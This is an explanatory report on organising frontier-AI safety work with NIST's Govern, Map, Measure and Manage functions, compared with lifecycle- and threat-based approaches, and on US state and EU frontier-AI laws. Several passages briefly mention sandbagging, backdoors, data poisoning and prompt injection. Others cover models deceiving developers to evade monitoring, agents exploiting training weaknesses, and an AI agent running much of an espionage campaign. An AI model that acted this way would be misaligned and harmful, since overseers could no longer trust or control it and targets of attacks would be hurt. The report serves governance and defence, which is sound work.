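# Governing frontier AI by function: using Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

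## What the four functions are and where they come from

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. A company that develops such models has to test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, decide whether to release them and deal with what happens afterwards, often for several models at once. One way to organise this safety work is by function, meaning the kinds of activity that must go on at all times, whatever stage each model has reached. The best-known scheme of this kind has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. They come from the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute, published in January 2023.

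NIST wrote the framework for voluntary use by organisations of every size and sector, so it is meant for a bank that buys a chatbot as much as for the company that trained it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes that frontier developers start with this framework. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the report on 13 October 2023, and it was posted to the preprint server arXiv in August 2024. The report recommends organising the work by function, by the phases of a model's development and by the methods attackers use. It takes its definition of "frontier" from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a frontier model must "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read strictly, that definition excludes every existing model, so it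 is more useful to apply the term to any model whose capabilities are at or near the top at the time.

### From a function down to a control

The framework divides functions into categories and categories into subcategories, and a label such as Map 1.5 identifies all three. "Map" is the function, the top-level kind of activity. The 1 is the first category under Map, a broad result that NIST words as "Context is established and understood." The 5 is the fifth subcategory in that category, a narrower result: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation has decided in advance to accept.

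NIST phrases all its subcategories this way, as outcomes to achieve. Map 1.5 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, what units to express it in, or who in the company decides.

To reach the outcome, the developer needs controls, which are specific safeguards or procedures. One control for Map 1.5 might be a written rule that training pauses whenever a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological-weapons knowledge, and resumes only after a particular executive has reviewed the result. Another might be a yearly review of the threshold. Cybersecurity has had a catalogue of controls for years. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 lists more than 1,000 in 20 families, and a typical one, "least privilege", is to give each user only the access that the user's tasks require. Ee and colleagues found no comparable catalogue for frontier AI in 2023 and urged NIST or an industry body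 to write one.

NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework, suggests actions for each subcategory. Organisations can use as many or as few of these as they like. In February 2026 a partnership headed by the US Treasury went further, releasing a version of the framework for the financial sector. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes this version, which has the same four functions with 230 controls under them. Each control adds a digit to the number of a NIST subcategory. For example, Govern 1.2 is NIST's outcome that the characteristics of trustworthy AI are part of an organisation's policies, and Govern 1.2.3 is the financial sector's control that the organisation writes a policy on acceptable use of AI.

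The remaining term is profile, a document that adapts a general framework to one sector, technology or kind of risk. The profile nearest to frontier AI is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley. It expands the brief wording of Map 1.5 into an instruction to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. In support, it cites another passage of the AI RMF, in which NIST recommends that development and deployment stop safely if catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. The profile keeps NIST's outcome and explains what it means for a company training very large models.

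### Size, and the place of Govern

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that sets out the whole structure, contains 4 functions, 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Build and keep up a culture of risk management, with the policies and lines of responsibility it needs | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Establish the context in which a system will operate and identify the risks that come with it | 5 | 18 |
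| Measure | Assess, analyse and track those risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Rank the risks by projected impact and act on them | 4 | 13 |
| All four | | 19 | 72 |

The number of subcategories in a function is a poor guide to its importance. Measure is the largest function mostly because its category on evaluating systems for trustworthiness has 13 subcategories, including separate ones for safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. Only one subcategory, Manage 1.1, covers whether development or deployment should go ahead at all.

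Govern applies to everything an organisation does about AI risk, whereas a team can map, measure and manage the risks of one system at one stage of its life. NIST calls Govern a cross-cutting function and says parts of it, especially those related to compliance and evaluation, should be built into each of the other three.

NIST puts risk tolerance under Map, in Map 1.5, but its account of Govern says that an organisation's governing authorities set the policies that determine that tolerance. The other functions also depend on it. Under Govern 1.3, it determines how much risk-management activity a system needs. Under Measure 2.6, the developer has to show that the system's remaining risk does not exceed it. The decision in Manage 1.1 about whether to proceed would be hard to make without it. A company that completes Map 1.5 and stops there has recorded its risk tolerance but has not bound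 anyone to it.

Because of these connections, the framework's actions do not form a checklist or necessarily an ordered sequence, as NIST states. NIST expects most users to put Govern in place first, then start with Map and continue to Measure or Manage, repeating the process as systems and circumstances change. Once a governance structure exists, an organisation may take the functions in any order and adopt all or some of the subcategories.

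This freedom suits a framework meant for everyone, but it also makes the claim "we follow the AI RMF" nearly uninformative, since two companies could both make it truthfully while having very few subcategories in common. Anyone judging a programme has to ask which outcomes the company chose and what evidence it has of achieving each.

### How the framework came about

NIST grouped risk work into functions before it turned to AI. Version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) had five: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST first wrote the CSF for operators of critical infrastructure, and many other organisations later adopted it. Like the AI RMF, the CSF divides its functions into smaller outcomes, and it links these to more detailed guidance. Ee and colleagues treat the AI RMF as the CSF's counterpart for AI.

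The two frameworks are organized differently, though. The CSF's original five functions roughly follow the course of an attack, from knowing what one owns to restoring it afterwards, while Map, Measure and Manage follow the steps of a judgement about risk. The AI RMF is the newer framework, but it had a Govern function first, in January 2023. The CSF gained one only with version 2.0, which NIST was still preparing that October. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists the current CSF functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

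In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to write an AI framework. NIST spent 18 months drafting it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists the steps: a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. Version 1.0 appeared on 26 January 2023. Ee and colleagues chose to build on the AI RMF partly because this consultation had produced a detailed text that government, industry and civil society had all contributed to.

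The framework covers both small and large models, and privacy and fairness as well as safety, without concentrating on catastrophe. This breadth was the difficulty for frontier developers, because somebody still had to work out which outcomes matter most and which controls would achieve them. Ee and colleagues wanted several independent safeguards for each high-priority outcome, an approach known in nuclear and computer security as defence in depth. They relied on guidance that CLTC was then drafting to choose the priorities.

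Two profiles have since filled part of the gap. NIST released its own, the Generative AI Profile, on 26 July 2024. It identifies twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation (a model's confident false statements), harmful bias, and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only some of the twelve concern frontier AI in particular. The profile also suggests more than two hundred actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Each action belongs to a particular function and subcategory, as *LAAF* (2026) explains, so a developer who already uses the AI RMF can add the actions to their existing work.

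The CLTC profile, by Barrett and colleagues, is narrower and is meant mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. Version 1.0 came out in 2023, and the latest, version 1.1, in January 2025. Version 1.1 adds actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile and more material on several risks that had become more pressing since 2023. One is sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test for dangerous capabilities. Another is that developers may be unable to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, from a model. The profile marks 11 of the 72 subcategories, including Map 1.5, as high priority and sets the guidance for them as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile.

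In February 2026 the same Berkeley centre published a separate 67-page profile for AI agents, systems that act with some independence. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports the profile's premise that agents bring risks model-focused guidance cannot adequately address. A developer whose models work mostly as agents, as frontier models now do, will probably want both documents.

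### Where the framework stands in December 2026

NIST is revising version 1.0, the current text, according to a notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but no revised version had appeared by early December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework.

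Judging by the wording of the 72 outcomes, the ordered cuts would change little. The outcomes don't mention misinformation or climate change by name, but Govern 3 is a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and Map 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. Govern 3 also includes an outcome on a different subject, Govern 3.2, which covers defining roles and responsibilities for people who oversee AI systems. If NIST deleted Govern 3 outright, it would need to move that outcome to another category, and every profile and internal document that cites the old numbers would need correcting.

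On 13 February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, asking it to "preserve the framework's core structure and functions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). Their members have a practical interest in this because they have already spent heavily on using the framework. NIST has continued to build on it, and in April 2026 released a concept note for a further profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The revision could still remove the four functions, but nothing so far suggests that it will.

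The framework is voluntary but has gained some practical force. *LAAF* lists federal procurement guidance, adoption by sector regulators, and references in state laws. Such support can be short-lived. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the framework as a basis for a legal defence, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, but the state repealed and replaced that act in 2026. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework. This did not affect the framework, because it is a NIST publication that never depended on the order.

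Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so it does not imply a machine cleverer than people. Agencies do not have to change older documents, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the institute's renamed topic page on AI, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original title.

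NIST's centre for work on advanced AI began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, CAISSI joined two security agencies to write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for developers whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. The three agencies linked the practices to individual controls in the CSF, so a frontier developer in the United States can expect to work with both of NIST's sets of functions.

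## Choosing between functions, lifecycle phases and threats

A developer could also organise its safety work around the phases a model passes through, or around the attacks it has to withstand. Ee and colleagues advise combining all three structures, based on the example of cybersecurity, which has never settled on one. They think that is reasonable because the field's systems and threats keep changing and attackers look for weak points. A company still has to start with one structure, and its choice affects which jobs get an owner and a deadline.

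### Organising by phase

A lifecycle approach assigns safety work to phases of development. Ee and colleagues propose six, adapted from a general model by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation:

1. Plan and design. The developer records the model's purpose and expected capabilities, chooses its architecture and safety features, and if possible sets the requirements that later decisions to proceed will use.
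2. Collect and process data. Staff gather and clean the training data, remove inappropriate material and check for tampering.
3. Train and align. The developer trains the model on secure computers, limits access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and adjusts its behaviour with further training.
4. Evaluate, iterate and mitigate. Testers inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the developer fixes what they find or delays the model.
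5. Staged deployment. After another risk assessment, the developer releases the model to trusted parties first, or decides against release.
6. Operate and monitor. The developer watches for misuse and unexpected effects, and restricts access if necessary.

The main attraction of the lifecycle approach is "shifting left", software engineers' term for dealing with safety early. Early repairs are usually cheaper. Ee and colleagues compare late repairs to finding defective steel rods in the concrete of a finished skyscraper. With AI, some late repairs may also be unreliable, because it is hard to remove knowledge from a model once it has learned it. Ee and colleagues found that proposals for AI safety in 2023 leaned heavily towards testing finished models and fixing their faults.

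Real development doesn't divide neatly into six phases. Microsoft's early security lifecycle assumed that teams moved once, in order, from requirements to release, and it became outdated as they adopted short, repeated cycles. Frontier developers test models while still training them, so phases 3 and 4 can overlap. A lifecycle plan also focuses on what the developer does. Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4, outside programmers were using it to build autonomous agents, which changed what people could do with the model without OpenAI starting a new phase.

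### Organising by threat

A threat-based approach starts from the methods attackers use. Its best-known tool is ATT&CK, a public database run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. In 2023 ATT&CK listed 14 tactics and more than 300 techniques. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as forging the digital tickets that prove a user has logged in. A defender can look up the techniques of the hacking groups it fears most, then imitate those techniques to see which ones its security tools detect.

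ATLAS is MITRE's machine-learning counterpart to ATT&CK. In 2023 it used ATT&CK's tactics, which suited security specialists but fitted AI poorly. An intruder in a company network may spend months extending their access, whereas an attacker can often make a model misbehave by sending a cleverly written prompt through its public interface (prompt injection). Ee and colleagues suggested adding tactics such as compromising the training pipeline and bypassing guardrails.

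They also wanted a second catalogue, covering attacks people carry out with AI against the rest of the world. They call this "effect on world", whereas ATLAS mostly covers "effect on model". They advised the new catalogue's owners to consider restricting access, because attackers could also learn from it.

Evidence on how useful these databases are comes mostly from ordinary cybersecurity. In 2020 the security company McAfee and the Berkeley centre that later wrote the profile for general-purpose AI surveyed 325 organisations in the US, the UK and Australia, each with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 81% used ATT&CK. Ee and colleagues report that 57% found it helpful for finding gaps in their security tools, and infer that the other 43% did not.

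McAfee's announcement instead reports that 57% *used* ATT&CK to find gaps. The remaining 43% would then include organisations that used it only for other purposes or never used it, so that share is not a failure rate. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, about seven in ten users of ATT&CK used it to look for gaps.

About 45% of respondents had trouble getting ATT&CK to work with their security products, and 43% found it hard to match events on their systems to its techniques. Fewer than half were highly confident that their tools would detect the techniques in ATT&CK's cloud version. These are opinions about conventional security, from a survey run partly by a company that sells it, but they suggest that a list of attacks is of limited use until somebody links each attack to a defence.

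The approach is also of little use where there is no attacker. Ee and colleagues give mass unemployment as an example, and an accident caused by an unreliable model would be another.

### The case for functions

The best argument for functions is that some essential work doesn't belong to any one phase or counter any particular attack. Somebody needs the authority to stop a training run, staff need training in risk, and somebody independent of the project has to check that the safety process works. A lifecycle plan would have to repeat these jobs in all six phases, and each team might assume that another had done them. The Govern function groups these jobs together and, if the company does it properly, gives them a single owner.

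This work also helps with risks that nobody foresaw. A company that has settled who can withdraw a model, and how, can use the same arrangement after a theft, a new kind of misuse or an unfamiliar malfunction. But the arrangement only helps if someone notices the problem, which often depends on knowing what to look for.

Ee and colleagues also expect functions to survive technical change. The state of the art went from a game-playing program in 2016 to large language models by 2023, but both needed someone to be responsible for their risks. Cybersecurity offers some evidence for this. NIST is revising a 2006 security handbook and organizing it around the CSF, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026). The CSF's original functions also remained when the framework was revised.

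However, a company can keep the same functions for years and still need to rewrite most of the controls under them. A NIST workshop report warned, for example, that incident procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

There was also a practical argument for using functions in 2023, since a detailed functional framework already existed. The framework also works at several levels, so a board can discuss four functions while an engineer works on a single subcategory.

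### The case against functions

The AI RMF is broad and does not rank its outcomes, which makes it hard to set priorities. A company could spend a year on the easy outcomes. The Berkeley profile helps by listing high-priority subcategories. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does something similar for the CSF, proposing a priority from 1 to 3 for every subcategory (Mondaq, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). Threat databases have the same weakness as the AI RMF, since neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS ranks its techniques.

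It is also hard to judge how well a functional programme covers a given threat. For example, a board cannot tell from a list of completed outcomes whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the company's newest model, because the list does not connect the company's controls to the methods such a service would use.

Cloud computing has the same problem, even with established catalogues of controls. Cloud security teams often struggle to show which attack techniques their controls address, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Bridging the Gap Between Cloud Security Controls and Adversary Behaviors*. MITRE (2026) and partners including Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase have since linked the Alliance's controls to ATT&CK. Frontier developers need to link the controls on their models to attack techniques in the same way.

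A related objection is that functions describe the defender's activities and omit the attacker's. Each team can find its own safeguard sound while an attacker finds a way around all of them.

Phases also handle timing better than functions do. Manage 1.1 doesn't specify when to decide whether to proceed. A company could achieve every outcome late, when it has already paid for the training run and most wants to release the model. The six-phase lifecycle puts requirements before training and a risk assessment before release.

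Timing is the easier of these weaknesses to fix, because a company can assign a date or lifecycle phase to each outcome. To identify what attackers might do, the company needs knowledge from outside the AI RMF.

### Three safeguards in three structures

The table places three safeguards in each structure. Choosing the subcategories required judgement, because NIST's outcomes are broad and more than one often fits.

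| Safeguard | By function | By phase | By threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Response to a high-priority risk (Manage 1.3) | Collect and process data | Misuse by users; tampering with the data |
| Staff reporting channel | Clear lines of communication (Govern 2.1) | No single phase | No particular attack |
| Safeguards on a model used only inside the company | Inventory of systems (Govern 1.6); means of shutting one down (Manage 2.4) | Unclear, since the model never reaches release | Theft, insiders and the model itself |

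Filtering training data might mean removing research on how to make pathogens more dangerous. The lifecycle is the clearest guide here because it shows that filtering has to happen before training. The functional structure is better for checking that the company identified the hazard first and measured the filter's effect afterwards, but the company could list the filter under Manage 1.3 after training had begun.

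Looking at threats shows that "filtering" covers two separate jobs, removing knowledge that users might misuse and catching examples that an attacker has planted to change the model's behaviour (data poisoning). A filter for dangerous biology could easily miss planted examples that have nothing to do with biology. Removing dangerous knowledge also doesn't fully prevent misuse, since a model may work out harmful answers from the material that remains.

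A staff reporting channel lets employees raise safety concerns with someone other than their own manager. Only the functional structure has a natural place for it. Employees may need the channel in any lifecycle phase. A report could expose an insider who is stealing a model, but the most valuable reports may involve no attacker. For example, an engineer might believe that managers have ignored a bad test result. A company working only from phases or threats could omit the channel without noticing.

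The functional entry can miss problems too. An email address that nobody reads might satisfy Govern 2.1 on paper. Considering the channel for raising concerns alongside the release decision sets a more demanding test: whether a concern reaches the person deciding while they can still change their mind.

Models used only inside a company are the hardest case for the lifecycle. In the IAPS version, deployment starts with release to trusted parties, and monitoring comes after that. A company might use a model internally for months to write code or run experiments, and the model would reach neither phase, even if it is the company's most capable and has access to sensitive systems. The functions do not depend on release, so the company still needs to include the model in its inventory and have a way to shut it down.

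The functional structure has a gap here too, because Ee and colleagues found that the AI RMF does not capture safeguards against insiders and weight theft. They referred developers to the CSF for those. A threat-based analysis would start with thieves and insiders, and it could include the model as an adversary, since Ee and colleagues count sophisticated goal-directed AI systems among possible adversaries. US agencies now plan for a similar threat, and their October 2026 incident practices advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses during training and evaluation, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports.

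### Whether functions should still come first

Ee and colleagues recommend starting with functions mainly because the AI RMF and the Berkeley guidance were the most developed resources in 2023. They rated the material for functions "OK" and the material for phases and threats "Limited". That material has grown unevenly across the three approaches in the three years since, so the recommendation needs checking.

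Resources on threats, such as NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, have improved a great deal. When the IAPS report came out, the taxonomy was still a first draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), and the public comment period had closed two weeks earlier. The newest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on AI agents and has a new index for them.

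The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the lifecycle stage at which they happen. It also describes ways to mitigate them. Because it covers both phases and threats, it should help a team learn what could go wrong with its training data, for example. NIST intends the draft as a common language for later standards and guides, so a company still has to decide who will act on it.

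ATLAS now comes out monthly and covers more attacks on agents and language models, according to MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Ee and colleagues named the 2023 list of risks from OWASP, a community of security experts, as a starting point, and OWASP has since published a 2026 edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new edition ranks ten risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first, and links them to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK.

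There is now some material on "effect on world" too. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) uses ATT&CK to classify the behaviour of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The sample covers only cyberattacks, and only people Anthropic caught and had enough information about. Even so, it is evidence of real misuse, and such evidence was scarce in 2023.

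The same analysis exposed a weakness in threat databases. One state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run much of an espionage campaign with little human help. The group used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as some attackers Anthropic rated as medium risk, yet Anthropic scored it 100, the maximum. The group was dangerous because the AI linked the steps together and chose what to do next, and ATT&CK had no entry for that.

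Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to a Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). Both additions are useful, but neither describes an agent directing a whole attack. A database that relies on observed attacks will tend to lag behind new ones, and the lag matters more when the technology changes quickly.

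Lifecycle resources seem to have grown least. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list a guide to secure software development for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models. The guide extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which Ee and colleagues recommended but left out of their lifecycle discussion because it does not describe a sequence of phases. The number of available controls has also grown, as the slides list sets of security controls for AI agents and language models. These sets partly provide the catalogue that Ee and colleagues requested, though they cover security and not every safety risk.

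The maturity argument therefore still favours functions over phases, but it is no longer a good reason to delay work on threats. In 2023 a developer would have had to compile much of the threat catalogue itself, but one starting now can use ATLAS and NIST's draft in the same month that it assigns responsibilities under Govern. A developer whose weights a hostile state might want should start work on threats immediately.

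The stronger reason to begin with functions is that they establish who is accountable for acting, which neither a list of attacks nor a timeline does. Once accountability is settled, a company can keep a single list of safeguards and record the outcome, phase and attacks that each one addresses. The attacks entry can safely be blank for a staff reporting channel, but a blank phase entry for an internal model probably means that nobody has set a date for reviewing it.

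## Govern: assigning responsibility and authority

Most of the 19 outcomes under Govern concern policies, roles and lines of communication. A company could write a document for each in a few weeks without changing how anybody works, so Govern is probably the easiest of the four functions to satisfy only on paper. Anyone judging a programme needs to know how to tell, in each of Govern's six categories, whether people follow the arrangements that the documents describe.

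### Govern 1: policies and legal duties

A developer needs written risk policies, a rule for how much scrutiny each system gets, a schedule for reviewing the whole process, an inventory of its systems and a plan for retiring them. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to recheck for possible misuses at every major stage and at least once a year. They also suggest reassessing risk before each new frontier training run, while the company can still avoid the expense. Retirement plans are limited because a developer cannot withdraw what other people build with model weights that it has published or that have been stolen.

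The inventory is a good place to test whether the policies guide the work. NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests that entries include known faults and the people responsible for oversight. If the inventory omits serious faults that engineers can name, or models that only staff use, the policies are not guiding the work.

The Govern 1.1 outcome covers legal requirements, which have grown quickly for frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things,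 the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and internal governance.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Large developers must summarise their assessments of these risks in a public report when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

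SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and gives the state some means of checking them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) calls this a critical first step but argues that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The law's definition of a critical safety incident supports this concern. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that copied this definition into its own incident policy would have no rule for escalating a theft of model weights until someone was injured or killed.

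New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act has the same thresholds as California's law and nearly the same framework requirements, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

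The EU AI Act covers more models. Article 53 requires documentation from providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* notes that EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay implementation of the Act. The Commission still gained its powers over general-purpose models that August.

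| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| If there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule in the Act |
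| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the provision. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to align with all three state laws.

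President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that discourages state AI laws such as these. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. SB 53 was still in effect in November 2026, when Singer and colleagues published their advice on implementing it.

### Where following the AI RMF has legal effect

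The AI RMF gives a developer little direct legal protection. Colorado's original AI Act, which never took effect, would have offered a defence only to companies that followed a recognised framework and also found and fixed their violations through testing, feedback or internal review. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the act's replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, has no such defence. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily bars the attorney general from enforcing it. Mondaq expects businesses to keep using governance frameworks anyway, to show that they took reasonable care.

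Texas still offers a defence under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. A company can escape liability if it both substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework and discovers its own violation through an internal review. Neither this defence nor Colorado's was designed for the catastrophic risks that most concern frontier developers. The Texas act mostly prohibits intentional abuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm, and Colorado's law concerns decisions about matters like jobs and loans.

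SB 53 may matter more here, even though it offers no defence for using the AI RMF. Large developers have to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their own frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company writes "we follow the AI RMF" in its published framework, the attorney general can check whether it does. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since they are less likely to break a commitment that requires little of them.

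### Govern 2: who has to do the work

Govern 2 is about accountability. Staff need training in AI risk, executives have to take responsibility for decisions about it, and everyone should know who does what. Barrett and colleagues give high priority to this last outcome, Govern 2.1, and begin with how a developer divides the work with the companies that build on its models.

Their rule is that a developer should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful about the risk, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Suppose a software company uses a frontier model to build an assistant for hospitals. The company knows how doctors will use the assistant, so it should assess the risks of that use. It cannot inspect the training data or test the model with its safeguards removed, so the model's developer has to look for dangerous capabilities.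 The developer should also identify foreseeable misuses, take precautions against them and tell the software company what it needs to know. The software company should report serious faults and near misses. If it trains the model further, it also takes on some of the developer's testing duties, because the extra training can add new capabilities.

The rule also covers developers that have the opportunity to develop the capability. A company worth billions cannot use its lack of biologists as an excuse for not testing for biological risks. Barrett and colleagues apply the rule to research systems that a developer never intends to release, which may have no customers or outside testers to notice a problem.

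Terms of service that make the customer responsible for every misuse, including misuse that only the developer could detect, suggest that the developer does not accept this division. Colorado's new law applies a similar principle to discrimination claims. Developers and the companies using their systems cannot shift responsibility for those claims by contract, according to Mondaq.

Inside the company, a chart that assigns risks to departments is weak evidence of accountability. Asking a named person what they could stop tomorrow, and whose permission they would need, gives better evidence. If the person responsible for a risk has no budget, cannot see the test results and has never delayed anything, they probably have little authority over that risk, whatever their title.

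### Three lines of defence

One way to divide responsibility inside a company is the "three lines of defence" model, which is common in finance and aviation. It separates the people who take risks from those who check them, and both from those who audit the system. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how AI companies could use it, and Barrett and colleagues recommend considering it. They suggest these reporting lines:

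| Line | Who | Job | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams | Build models and manage the risks they create | Chief executive |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff, under a chief risk officer | Support the builders, and challenge them | Board or its risk committee |
| Third | Internal audit | Check independently whether the other two are working | Board or its audit committee |

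For example, if a new model scores close to the company's limit on a test of biological-weapons knowledge, the research team that ran the test might propose an extra safeguard. The risk team then asks whether the test was hard enough and whether the safeguard would work, and it can take an objection to the board. Internal audit later examines whether the risk team saw all the results and whether anyone acted on any objection it raised.

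It is less clear where a technical safety team belongs. Barrett and colleagues say the second line can include it, but Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid this, partly because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Another problem is that safety researchers at frontier developers often build the safeguards themselves. A team that trained a model to refuse dangerous requests should not be the only one judging whether the refusals work.

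Schuett's best argument for the model is that internal auditors can find practices that look good on paper but fail in use. They can also give the board information independently of executives, which outside directors need because they work part-time and otherwise depend heavily on those executives. External auditors can do some of this, but they may lack context, and companies may not want to show them unreleased research.

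The model has a mixed reputation elsewhere. Builders often gain more from pursuing profit than from being cautious. The people checking them may be too close to them or know too little to challenge them, a particular danger when only the people who trained a new AI model understand it. The checkers may also not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Critics add that the governance model is bureaucratic and that, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", it creates a false sense of security.

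Evidence that the model reduces risk is poor. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. The closest evidence is a survey on internal audit alone, covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions. The case for using the model at an AI company therefore rests mostly on its plausibility.

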